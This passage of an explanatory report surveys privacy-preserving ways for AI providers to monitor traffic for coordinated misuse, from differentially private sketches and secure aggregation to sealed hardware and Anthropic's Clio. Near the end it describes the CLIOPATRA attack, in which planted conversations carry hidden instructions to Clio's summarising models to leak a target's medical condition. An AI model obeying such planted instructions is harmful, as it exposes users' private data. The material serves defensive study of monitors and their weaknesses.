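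Misra-Gries needs a different treatment because it stores a list of labels. If removing one prompt makes a label disappear from the list, adding noise to the counts doesn't hide the disappearance. Lebeda and Tětek (2023) solved this in *Better Differentially Private Approximate Histograms and Heavy Hitters using the Misra-Gries Sketch*. As Holland explains, they showed that changing one prompt can make the lists differ by at most two labels, which typically have counts of at most one. The program adds noise and then removes every label whose noisy count is below a threshold, so the labels that differ almost never appear. At an epsilon of 1, a threshold of a few dozen is enough, far below the error of up to 1,000 that Misra-Gries already has at the invented provider. Protecting an account that sends many prompts, rather than a single prompt, takes more noise and a higher threshold.

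Adding one account changes the true number of different accounts by one, but it can change a HyperLogLog's estimate by more, so the noise has to be large enough to hide the larger change. For example, with 256 registers and 500 accounts, about 36 registers are still empty, and an account that fills one of them raises the estimate by about seven.

### Releasing counts all day

To stop hacking in time, the provider may want a new running total every minute. Dwork and colleagues call this continual observation. The privacy guarantee then has to cover all the day's totals together.

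Adding fresh noise to every running total works badly, because a prompt sent at nine in the morning affects every total after that. When several results are published about the same data, their epsilons add up, so with 1,440 totals a day, each one would need 1,440 times as much noise. Publishing a noisy count for each minute and adding those up works much better, because each prompt then affects only one count. But the noise in the total still grows with the square root of the number of minutes.

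The binary-tree method reduces the noise further for long streams. The program keeps noisy counts for single minutes, pairs of minutes, blocks of four, blocks of eight and so on. To get the total after seven minutes, it adds the counts for minutes 1 to 4, minutes 5 to 6 and minute 7, so the total includes three noise values instead of seven. A prompt belongs to one block of each length, so with T releases it affects about log₂ T counts.

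This table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the day's last total, at an epsilon of 1 for a single prompt. The figures for the tree are for the worst case, in which the total needs a block of every length.

| How often the program releases a total | Fresh noise on every total | Separate counts added up | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | about 2,000 | 54 | 52 |
| Every second | about 122,000 | 416 | 99 |
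| After each of a billion prompts | 1.4 billion | about 45,000 | 232 |

The tree is hardly worth the trouble for a total every minute. For a total after every prompt, it makes an impossible task feasible. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − β, all the totals are within

4 log(1/β) (log T)^2.5 / ε

of the truth. They also proved that no private counter can avoid an error that grows at least in proportion to log T. Chan, Shi and Song (2010) designed a similar counter and extended it to lists of the most popular items.

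All these figures are for noise that protects a single prompt. Protecting an account that may add 20 prompts to the same count requires 20 times as much noise, or about 1,000 even with a release every minute.

A private sketch needs one such tree for each counter. An earlier design by Epasto and colleagues updated every counter in the table for each prompt, because updating only the counters that the prompt touched would reveal which ones they were. With this design, the invented provider's table would need 27 million updates per prompt.

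Holland avoids most of this work with LazySketch, which keeps one table of exact recent counts and another of the private counts that the program publishes. When a prompt arrives, the program updates the exact table as usual. It then moves one column of exact counts into the private table, adds noise, and resets that column of the exact table to zero. It takes the columns in a fixed order, so no one can learn anything about the prompt from the timing.

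On artificial streams of about a million items, LazySketch processed up to 250 times as many items per second as the earlier design. It was also more accurate with the same amount of memory, because each private counter receives fewer updates and takes up less space. Both private designs still needed much more memory per column than an ordinary Count-Min. In 24 KB, Count-Min had room for 2,000 columns, LazySketch for 55 and the earlier design for 33.

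Holland also tested a version that lists heavy hitters, using 26.6 million source addresses from real internet traffic. With 80 KB of memory, it found every heavy hitter and reported no false ones at an epsilon of 0.32 or more. Processing took about 14 microseconds per item on a laptop, so one laptop could handle about 71,000 prompts a second, roughly six times the invented provider's traffic.

The accuracy results are less relevant to this provider because a heavy hitter in the test had to make up at least one in 256 items, while the invented campaign makes up one prompt in 100,000. Holland also set δ to 0.001, which is far too lax for 100 million accounts.

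The list itself creates a further problem. The program keeps c candidate labels, and to stop a rare one from revealing somebody's prompt, it reports a label only if its estimate is above at least

5t/c + c + 3γ,

where t is the number of prompts so far and γ is an allowance for noise. For a billion prompts, the best choice of c is about 71,000. The threshold is then at least 141,000 prompts, 14 times the size of the campaign. A provider can avoid this by using a fixed set of labels, such as a million cluster numbers, and looking up every one in the private table. The guarantee allows any number of look-ups.

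LazySketch's delay also grows with the size of the table. With 2.7 million columns, the invented provider would take about four minutes to update them all. An item that arrives 10,000 times a day at a steady rate would be undercounted by at most about 27, but the proven limit on the undercount is 2.7 million, because every prompt in those four minutes could be the same. Pagh and Sejer (2026), in *A Fast Gaussian Mechanism under Continual Observation, with Applications*, criticise this delay and remove it. Their method generates noise for a counter only when someone looks it up. Each look-up takes the same short time, however long ago the last one was, and the noise is exactly what a full binary tree would produce.

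Private Misra-Gries does not carry over to continual release. Holland explains that the labels that differ between two lists can change as the stream goes on, and someone who watches every release can follow the changes.

When counting accounts, a program can report only occasionally. *A Simple Black-Box Framework for Differentially Private Continual Release on Data Streams* (Gogate, Tomashevsky and Zhou, 2026) describes a method that uses a series of thresholds, each a fixed percentage above the last. The program adds noise to its comparisons and reports only when a count has reached the next threshold, so it uses its privacy budget on a few dozen reports instead of a billion estimates. The method works for any count that can only grow, but its proven error bound is far too large for a small campaign. If the invented provider accepted an error of 50 percent at an epsilon of 1, the formula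 would allow a further error of tens of thousands of accounts. The real error may be much smaller, but the provider would have to measure it.

### If an intruder reads the memory

The methods for continual release protect the program's published output but not its stored data. LazySketch's table of recent counts is exact, and its list of candidates contains labels not hidden by noise. Even its private table would not protect the counts from an intruder, because the algorithm as Holland writes it stores each block's exact count next to the noise, which the intruder can ignore. Pagh and Sejer's method, which creates noise only when someone looks up a counter, also leaves exact counts in memory.

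So anyone with access to the memory and the hash functions could read the counts without noise, regardless of the epsilon the provider publishes. The records that enforce the caps pose a greater privacy risk because they connect labels to accounts.

*Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms*, by Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), introduced pan-privacy to protect the memory as well. They give the example of urine samples that baseball players provided for a statistical study of drug use. Investigators later used the samples in a criminal case, which exposed 104 players who had tested positive.

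A simple counter is easy to protect against an intruder who sees its memory once. The program starts the counter at a random number instead of zero, so the memory never contains the true count. It adds fresh noise when it publishes the total, because otherwise an intruder who had seen the counter at noon could subtract that number from the published total and learn the exact count for the afternoon. The continual counter of Dwork and colleagues works this way. A Count-Min table consists of simple counters, so a designer can protect it in a similar way, as long as something else enforces the caps.

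Counting different accounts is much harder, because the program has to recognise repeats without remembering who has already appeared. In *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms*, the program keeps one random bit for each account it follows. At the start, every bit is 1 with probability 1/2. Each time an account appears, the program draws its bit again, this time with probability 1/2 + ε/4 of a 1. An account that appears 50 times has the same chance of a 1 as an account that appears once, and nobody can tell from a single bit whether the account appeared at all. If θ is the share of bits that are 1 at the end, the estimated share of accounts that appeared is

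4(θ − 1/2)/ε,

plus a little Laplace noise. The total privacy loss is 2ε.

This method produces large errors. With a bit for each of the invented provider's 100 million accounts and a total epsilon of 1, the typical error is 40,000 accounts. Hashing the accounts into a smaller table reduces the error a lot. In a table of 1,000 bits, the campaign's 500 accounts would affect about 390 bits, and the typical error would be about 130. That might be enough to notice the campaign if the provider were checking one item, but it wants to check a million, and many harmless items would have errors of 390 bits or more by chance. By comparison, Laplace noise on an exact count has a standard deviation of only 1.4 at the same epsilon.

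Dwork and colleagues could estimate how many heavy hitters a stream contained but did not try to name them. The elements of their streams were users, so naming the heavy hitters would have meant naming people. A monitor that counts labels and protects accounts can name a label that hundreds of accounts share without revealing any one account.

Repeated intrusions are harder to withstand. Randomising the bits again after each known intrusion shrinks the difference between accounts that appeared and those that did not, so the estimates soon become useless. For counting accounts, Dwork and colleagues proved that no accurate program with limited memory can withstand even two undetected intrusions. Their paper on continual observation shows that a private counter that withstands n intrusions must have an error of at least order √n.

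A small secret store that no intruder can reach would make most of this unnecessary. Dwork and colleagues are sceptical of this solution because a court could demand the secret store along with the table. The store would still help against a thief or a curious employee. A provider that promises protection only against those two could reasonably keep exact counters behind strict access controls, but it should not tell customers that its memory is differentially private.

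### What adds up over a year

Privacy losses also add up from day to day. If a provider publishes counts every day with an epsilon of 1, someone who uses the same account all week has a total epsilon of up to 7. Suppose an employer is 1 percent sure that an employee asks about a particular illness every day. One day's counts can raise that to at most 2.7 percent, but a week's counts can raise it to at most 92 percent. A day on which the employee sends nothing adds nothing to the total. Changing the label keys daily makes the counts harder to connect, but the formal total stays the same, because the guarantee has to hold against someone who has the keys.

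Adding the daily epsilons overstates the total privacy loss when each one is small, because a reader is unlikely to get the most revealing result every day. Pagh and Sejer use zero-concentrated differential privacy, a measure that handles repeated releases better. Its parameter, ρ, is at most ε²/2 for a program with privacy ε. The daily values of ρ are added together, and a standard formula converts a total of ρ into an epsilon of ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

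| Epsilon per day | Scale of the Laplace noise, one item per account | Sum over 365 days | Tighter total over 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 365 | about 306 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 36.5 | about 14 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.65 | about 1.2 |

An epsilon of 306 gives effectively no protection, because it allows the odds that a suspicion is true to grow by a factor with more than 130 digits. A provider that advertises "an epsilon of 1" should therefore state what period it covers and what unit it protects.

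A yearly epsilon of 1 is possible, but it makes the counts much noisier. Even with the tighter calculation and Gaussian noise, the noise added to each daily count needs a standard deviation of about 125 if an account may touch one item a day. If it may touch 20, the standard deviation is about 560, which is more than the number of accounts in the invented campaign.

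## Who does the counting, and what they can see

A machine has to read and label each prompt before anything can be counted. At an AI provider, this is usually the machine that answers the prompt. No counting method can hide the prompt from that machine, but the provider can choose who sees the labels next and what it keeps after deleting the prompt.

There are four main arrangements. The errors in this table are standard deviations for one count at the invented provider, which has 100 million accounts, assuming an epsilon of 1 and at most one item per account.

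| Who counts | Whom users have to trust | Error from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, which adds noise to the totals | The provider | 1.4 accounts |
| The provider, after each user has added noise | Nobody | 9,600 accounts or more |
| Several servers, none of which sees the labels | The servers' owners, not to combine their data | None, unless the servers add some |
| Sealed hardware that runs published code | The chip's manufacturer | 1.4 accounts |

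The calculations so far have assumed that users trust the provider. This is the least demanding arrangement, and companies already study chatbot use this way. For example, in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) group conversations and extract keywords with differential privacy. The drawback is that the provider holds the exact data in memory.

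### Noise added by each user

With local privacy, each user's own software adds noise before it reports anything. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) proposed a well-known system of this kind in *RAPPOR*. The software turns an item into a row of bits and flips some of them at random. *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) explains that the software stores the result permanently, then randomises the stored bits again for every report. Someone who averages many reports about the same item can recover only the stored bits, which are already noisy. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, cite a system Apple described in 2017 as an example of local noise, and note that such systems give less accurate results than adding noise to the totals.

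The loss of accuracy is enormous when the group of interest is small. Suppose the invented provider asks every account one yes-or-no question, whether it sent a particular item today. At an epsilon of 1, each account's software gives the true answer with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent, and the false one otherwise. If nobody sent the item, about 27 million accounts still answer yes, and this number typically varies by about 4,400. The invented campaign's 500 accounts would raise it by only about 230. When the provider corrects for the false answers, the standard error of the estimated count is

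√(n e^ε) / (e^ε − 1),

where n is the number of accounts. For 100 million accounts, that is about 9,600.

To detect a campaign reliably, the provider needs a count well above this error. If it accepts one false alarm in ten million checks, it has to set the threshold at 5.2 standard errors. To exceed that threshold 95 percent of the time, a campaign has to be 1.6 standard errors above it, or about 66,000 accounts in total. Alibaba's campaign, with about 25,000 accounts, would probably have gone unnoticed even if every account had sent the same item.

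A monitor that checks a million labels does even worse, because an account can't answer a million questions at an epsilon of 1 each. *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2021) compares methods designed for long lists of items. The more accurate ones have about four times the variance of the single question, so the standard error doubles to about 19,200 and the smallest detectable campaign grows to about 131,000 accounts. Two of these methods come from *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2017), which improved on basic RAPPOR by choosing better probabilities for flipping the bits.

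The error would be smaller if fewer accounts reported. With one million accounts, the single question would have a standard error of about 960, and a campaign would need about 6,600 accounts to be detectable. But if only accounts with suspicious prompts reported, sending a report would reveal that the account had sent such a prompt.

Another problem with relying on users' software is that the operator of a campaign controls its own and can make it answer no every time. The provider could prevent this by having the machine that answers the prompt add the noise and then delete the true label. BinaryShield, Microsoft's system for sharing fingerprints of attacks, also adds its noise on the service's side. With this design, a thief or a court would find only noisy records, but users would again have to trust the provider, and the counts would be as inaccurate as before.

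### Splitting the data between servers

Several servers can add up users' private numbers without any server seeing an individual number. In *Prio* (2017), each user's software splits its number into random-looking parts, called shares, and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the shares it receives. The servers then combine their totals to get the sum of the users' numbers.

This example has two servers and three accounts. The first and third accounts sent the item. All sums wrap around at 11, the way hours on a clock wrap around at 12.

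| | True number | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Account 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Account 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The totals 8 and 5 add up to 13, which wraps around to 2, the correct count. Neither server learns anything from its own column, because each share alone is a random number. The full version of Prio also protects the total from malicious users, who might otherwise submit 1,000 instead of 0 or 1.

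Prio works well for a short, fixed list of items. With a million clusters, the simple version would require each account to send a separate number for each cluster. At four bytes per number, the accounts would together send each server about 400 TB a day.

*Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (Boneh, Boyle and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with Poplar, a system in which two servers search for popular strings of bits. The servers count how many strings begin with 0 and how many with 1, extend the beginnings that enough users share, and discard the rest. Boneh and colleagues estimate that with 20 machines on each side, Poplar could process ten million users in just over an hour. Poplar reveals the popular beginnings as well as the popular strings, which would matter little if the strings were keyed hashes. But published tests of Poplar looked for strings that 0.1 percent of users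 shared, or 100,000 accounts at the invented provider. A search for strings that only 500 accounts shared might have to follow up to 200 times as many beginnings.

An AI provider could have the machines that answer prompts split each label into two parts, sending one to a counting server at the company and the other to a counting server at an independent organisation. The operator of a campaign could not falsify these reports, because the provider's machines would produce them. Once those machines had deleted the prompt and its label, a thief would have to break into both servers to recover the label, and a court would have to obtain the data from both organisations.

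### Opening a label only when enough accounts send it

*STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler scheme, in which one server collects encrypted reports and can read a label only after a set number of users have sent it. The scheme uses secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a certain number of them together reveal it, but any fewer reveal nothing about it.

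The scheme works as follows when the threshold is two accounts:

1. Each account's software sends its label, in disguised form, to a randomness server. That server applies a secret key and returns a random-looking number without learning the label. Accounts with the same label get the same number.
2. The software cuts the number into three parts. It makes an encryption key from the first part and uses that key to encrypt the label. Suppose the first part is 5.
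3. The second part determines the slope of a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5. If the slope is 3, the line is y = 5 + 3x. Each account picks a random point on this line, such as (2, 11) for one account and (7, 26) for another.
4. The software sends the counting server the encrypted label, its point and the third part of the number, which serves as a tag.
5. The counting server groups reports with the same tag. A single point lies on infinitely many lines, so one report reveals nothing about the key. Two points fix the line, which gives the server the 5, the encryption key and the label.

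For a threshold of 500, the software would use a curve that takes 500 points to determine. The counts are exact, so STAR doesn't need a large number of users to offset noise. With 100,000 reports, STAR took less than half a second, compared with almost 14 minutes for Poplar. Aggregating a million reports with a threshold of 1,000 took STAR 20 seconds, and running the whole system cost about 47 cents. If costs rise in proportion, one report a day from each of the invented provider's accounts would cost about $47 a day.

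STAR protects unusual labels much better than predictable ones. If labels are predictable, the counting server could query the randomness server for every possible one in advance and learn all the tags. Answering these queries for a million cluster numbers would take the randomness server only about 14 minutes of computing. Davidson and colleagues limit such guessing by having users fetch their random numbers in one period and send their reports in the next, after the randomness server has changed its key. This delays the alarm, and although shorter periods would reduce the delay, they would also divide a campaign into smaller groups, as frequent key changes do in a sketch.

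The threshold also provides no differential privacy. The counting server sees the size of every group, including those it can't open. It could also add fake reports, and 499 of them would be enough to open a label that one real user had sent. An AI provider could generate these reports because it can create as many accounts as it likes on its own service.

Users can send their reports through a relay that removes their identities, but the provider then cannot tell which accounts to investigate. Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping the identities when the purpose is to find a botnet, a network of machines under one person's control. The same reason for keeping them would apply when monitoring for coordinated misuse.

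### Complaints about encrypted messages

*Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) describes FACTS, the system outside AI that is most similar to a campaign monitor. It is designed for services such as WhatsApp and Signal, which cannot read messages and so depend on recipients to report false ones. FACTS counts the complaints in a sketch and reveals a message and its original author to the service only when roughly a set number of people have complained.

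The sketch is a table of bits that all start at 0. For up to a million complaints a day and a threshold of 100, it has 96 million bits and takes 12 MB. Each message has about 740 random positions in the table, and each user has about 473,000 positions that they may change. A message and a user share 3.7 positions on average. To complain, the user's app changes one of the shared positions from 0 to 1. About 3 percent of users share no position with the message, so their apps change another of the user's positions to keep the service from noticing a difference.

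The service sees who complained and which bit changed, but not which message the complaint was about. A recipient's app can work out the message's positions and count how many are 1. After a million complaints, about eight of those positions will be 1 because of complaints about other messages, and the threshold allows for this. When the count is high enough, the app sends the message to the service. In tests with thresholds from 100 to 1,000, the number of complaints needed had a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 percent.

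This capacity would suit the invented provider's filtered stream of a million prompts a day. With a threshold of 100, the monitor would detect the campaign if about 500 accounts sent the same label, but not if those accounts used 100 wordings, each sent by about 82 of them. Liu and colleagues say that FACTS works best with thresholds in the hundreds or higher.

FACTS depends on recipients who want to complain, but only the provider receives a campaign's prompts. The machine that answers the prompts would have to file the complaints itself. FACTS also attaches a random tag to each message, which stays with the message when people forward it. Someone who guesses the text therefore cannot find the positions where its complaints are recorded. Two people who type the same prompt don't share a tag, so the monitor would have to derive the positions from the prompt's label, and someone who guessed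 the label could find them.

A large enough group of dishonest users can also expose an innocent message by complaining about it. Liu and colleagues therefore limit each user's complaints and suggest that a person review the message before the service acts.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. It can also produce evidence of which program it is running. If the hardware works as intended, others can get an accurate count without trusting the owner.

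Google uses such hardware to study how people use Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that when users opt in, their phones encrypt some transcripts and attach a list of the programs that may process them. A key service, also running in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. A language model sorts each transcript into a topic, and another program counts the topics and adds noise. Only the noisy counts leave the sealed hardware.

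Outsiders can check this because Google publishes the code and records the approved programs in a public log. A phone uploads data only if the key service and the list of programs appear in that log. Lagzdin and Ramage report an epsilon of 1 per user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload, so protecting a user for a week requires scheduling that user's uploads carefully.

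This arrangement could solve the problem of exact counts in memory for a campaign monitor. The sealed program could hold the secret keys, the exact table and the record of which account sent what, and release only noisy totals. A court could still order the provider to change the program. But the keys for data already uploaded would work only with programs approved when that data was uploaded, and any new program would have to appear in the public log before it could read later data.

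Cheu and colleagues point out that the privacy guarantee depends only on the program that limits each contribution and adds the noise, so outsiders can check it without knowing how the system labels each upload. A provider could therefore publish that program to prove that it sees only noisy counts, and keep its labelling rules secret so that operators can't use them to evade the monitor.

The current system's capacity is small compared with a large provider's traffic. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the system runs a four-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors and handles around 100,000 inputs in a batch. The invented provider would need about ten batches a day for the filtered stream and 10,000 for all its traffic. Hashing prompts would take far less computing than processing them with a language model.

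Sealing only the monitor also leaves the prompt exposed on the machine that answers it. To protect the prompt there, the provider has to run the main model in sealed hardware too. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run such services, though users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the systems that monitor abuse. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a similar service in which prompts and answers are readable only inside the sealed processors. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests enforcing misuse checks inside the sealed hardware instead of collecting users' chats.

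Encryption that lets a model compute on a prompt without decrypting it would remove the need to trust the hardware, but *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system of this kind that produces only about 0.2 tokens a second. A 500-token answer would take more than 40 minutes.

Sealed hardware has known weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of encrypted data or a program's running time. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a small device between a memory chip and its slot. SecurityWeek reports that the device costs less than $1,000 and that the attack works against the latest sealed processors from Intel and AMD, including the AMD technology Google uses for Recorder. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects several recent generations of the company's server chips.

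The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that sealed hardware is supposed to withstand this kind of access. The objection is especially serious here because the provider, or the cloud company it rents from, owns the building and the machines. Sealed hardware therefore protects the data much better against a curious employee or a remote hacker than against a provider determined to read it.

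Google has since combined the hardware with cryptography. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a method in which phones encrypt their numbers and a server adds them up without decrypting them. Small groups of phones help decrypt the total, with noise added. Someone who broke into the sealed hardware would still not see any individual's number. Google is using the method to evaluate safety classifiers on Android phones. Since it produces sums, it would suit a fixed table of counters better than a search for unknown labels.

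### Campaigns spread over several companies

If the operator divided the invented campaign evenly among five providers of the same size, each would see 100 accounts. The CountSketch noise calculated earlier has a standard deviation of about 35, so the campaign's count at each provider would be 2.9 standard deviations above zero. Among a million labels, about 2,000 would reach that level through noise alone. If the providers added their tables together, the count would be 500, while the standard deviation of the noise would grow to only about 78. That would put the campaign 6.4 standard deviations above zero, a level that noise alone would almost never reach. Harmless prompts would also add to the combined count, so the gain would be smaller for common requests.

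The arithmetic would take little computation. Each provider could split its table between two independent servers, as in Prio, and the servers would publish only the noisy totals, so no provider would see a rival's counts. Each table takes only about 109 MB, so this setup would avoid the huge uploads that Prio would need from individual accounts.

Agreeing on labels is harder. All five providers would have to clean up prompts the same way, use the same hash functions or embedding model, and change their keys at the same time. A randomness server like the one in STAR could compute the labels, so that no provider could test guesses with a shared key. The server could limit the number of requests, but a provider with a billion prompts a day could easily hide a few guesses among its real prompts. The providers would also have to trust each other to limit how much each account adds, because one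 false table could create an alarm about a competitor's customers.

Privacy rules can prevent even services within the same company from sharing prompts with each other. Gill and colleagues designed BinaryShield to address this problem. Noisy totals reveal much less than prompts, but lawyers would still have to decide whether a provider's contracts with its customers allow it to contribute to those totals.

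Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the same three have discussed creating a standards body. Either organisation could perhaps run one of the counting servers, but if the providers controlled it, users would have little assurance that the two servers were independent.

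Competition law makes companies cautious about working together. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports an antitrust suit against four companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". Both disputes concern a coordinated slowdown of AI development, which would restrict competition far more than sharing a count of suspicious prompts would.

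The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses the continuing dispute over whether safety cooperation needs new legal protection. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by releasing only labels above a high threshold, since rivals might learn from a full table which kinds of work are growing.

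Joint counting would still cover only the companies that take part. An operator could move some of its requests to a provider outside the group, or run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no provider sees the prompts.

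## Letting language models summarise the traffic

A sketch can reveal that 500 accounts sent the same item, but once the provider has deleted the text, nobody can tell from the count what those accounts wanted. Some providers already use more readable summaries. A language model describes each conversation in a sentence or two, a program groups similar descriptions, and staff see a title and a size for each large group. This method handles paraphrases well and can find topics that nobody thought to search for. Reporting only large groups protects privacy but also hides small campaigns.

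### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the best-documented system of this kind, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It takes a sample of conversations through five stages:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
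2. A program turns each description of a request into an embedding and groups the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm picks a number of central points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. The program discards every group that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 descriptions from each remaining group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and two sentences on what sets the group apart.
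5. Another model rates what the larger model wrote from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the program deletes groups with unacceptable ratings.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, the automatic rater found private information in about 10 percent of them, 1.5 percent of the individual descriptions and none of the group descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It put 94 percent of them under the right broad heading, compared with 84 percent for a similar set of harmful chats.

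They estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that rate, if each of the invented provider's 100 million accounts held one conversation a day, processing every conversation would cost about $49,000 a day.

### What Clio found

Clio revealed several campaigns whose individual conversations looked harmless. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff found the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to start sexually explicit role-play. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues say that simple text matching would have missed several of these campaigns.

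However, Anthropic runs Clio differently when looking for misuse. The company turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual's behaviour, but that promise describes the research version. The version that caught the campaigns relied on access controls to protect users and excluded customers with zero-retention agreements.

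Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing classifiers. They had a model score each of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures broadly agreed, but about half the variation between groups remained unexplained.

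The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

This comparison takes one model's score as correct. On a sample of 200 conversations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is good but far from perfect. The comparison also measures only the harmfulness of individual conversations, so it does not show how many coordinated campaigns Clio or the classifiers missed.

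Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used a model to select conversations related to US politics, then ran Clio on those. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) puts election-related activity at under 0.5 percent of all use, rising to just over 1 percent in the last weeks before the vote. Filtering the conversations this way made any campaign about the election a much larger share of those that remained. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

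In March 2025 Anthropic reported that investigators had used Clio in misuse cases that ended in bans. They combined it with classifiers and hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries.

### Anthropic Insights in 2026

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers saw only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. When a study reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the group-level data to its safety staff.

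Anthropic's staff reviewed every group by hand before releasing the data. They altered or removed fewer than 5 percent of the groups in each study, including ones that described how users got around safeguards. The company found the process slow and expensive. It started working with the researchers in February and published the first results in August.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against treating group sizes as measurements. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a group that seems to have doubled overnight may only reflect a different division of the conversations. A monitor that looks for sudden rises would have to keep the groups' central points fixed from one day to the next. The models also tend to overstate problems. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, they will report one, however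 minor, and the group's title may then exaggerate it, which leaves a safety team with more harmless groups to review.

### Why a minimum group size is weak protection

A minimum group size is easy to explain to customers. Nobody appears in a report unless enough other people did something similar. It is a loose version of k-anonymity, an older rule under which each published record must match at least k people. But it protects a person only if the reader doesn't already know too much about the group, unlike differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from a result.

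Readers can work out the size of a category left out for being too small by subtracting the published figures from the total. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, 70 percent with "low" frustration and 29 percent with "medium". The report leaves out "high" because the category is too small, but the reader can tell that it contains exactly one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

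The minimum also relies on 50 accounts belonging to about 50 people, but a single operator with hundreds of accounts could make up a whole group.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) turns this weakness into an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for the models that summarise them. The number planted is one fewer than the minimum group size. If the target's conversation joins them, the group reaches the minimum and its published description may reveal the target's secret. Otherwise Clio discards the group, so the minimum size helps the attacker by removing groups that don't contain the target's conversation.

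The test used 100 invented medical conversations, each hidden in turn among 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The minimum group size was 50. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and could decline to guess when the output contained nothing useful.

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
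|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65 percent | 98.4 percent |
| LLaMA | 20 percent | 100 percent |
| Gemma | 19 percent | 100 percent |
| Claude | 17 percent | 100 percent |

The 65 percent in the paper's summary is therefore for Qwen models, which Anthropic doesn't use in Clio. For comparison, a model that guessed every patient's disease from the age, sex and symptom alone was right 22 percent of the time.

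The attack also became less effective as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack extracted the disease from 26 percent of the conversations when there were 1,000 chats, 8 percent when there were 10,000 and 2 percent when there were 100,000. Every answer was still correct. Annamalai and colleagues consider even 2 percent a serious breach, since privacy should hold for every user, not just on average.

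Clio's final check, a model that rates descriptions, did not stop the attack. It flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and gave the best possible rating to more than half of all descriptions from successful attacks. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or locations, and that age and sex were common details. That is a sensible way to judge a description in isolation, but an attacker who already knows the patient's age, sex and symptoms needs to learn only the disease.

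### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether anyone could carry it out in practice. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

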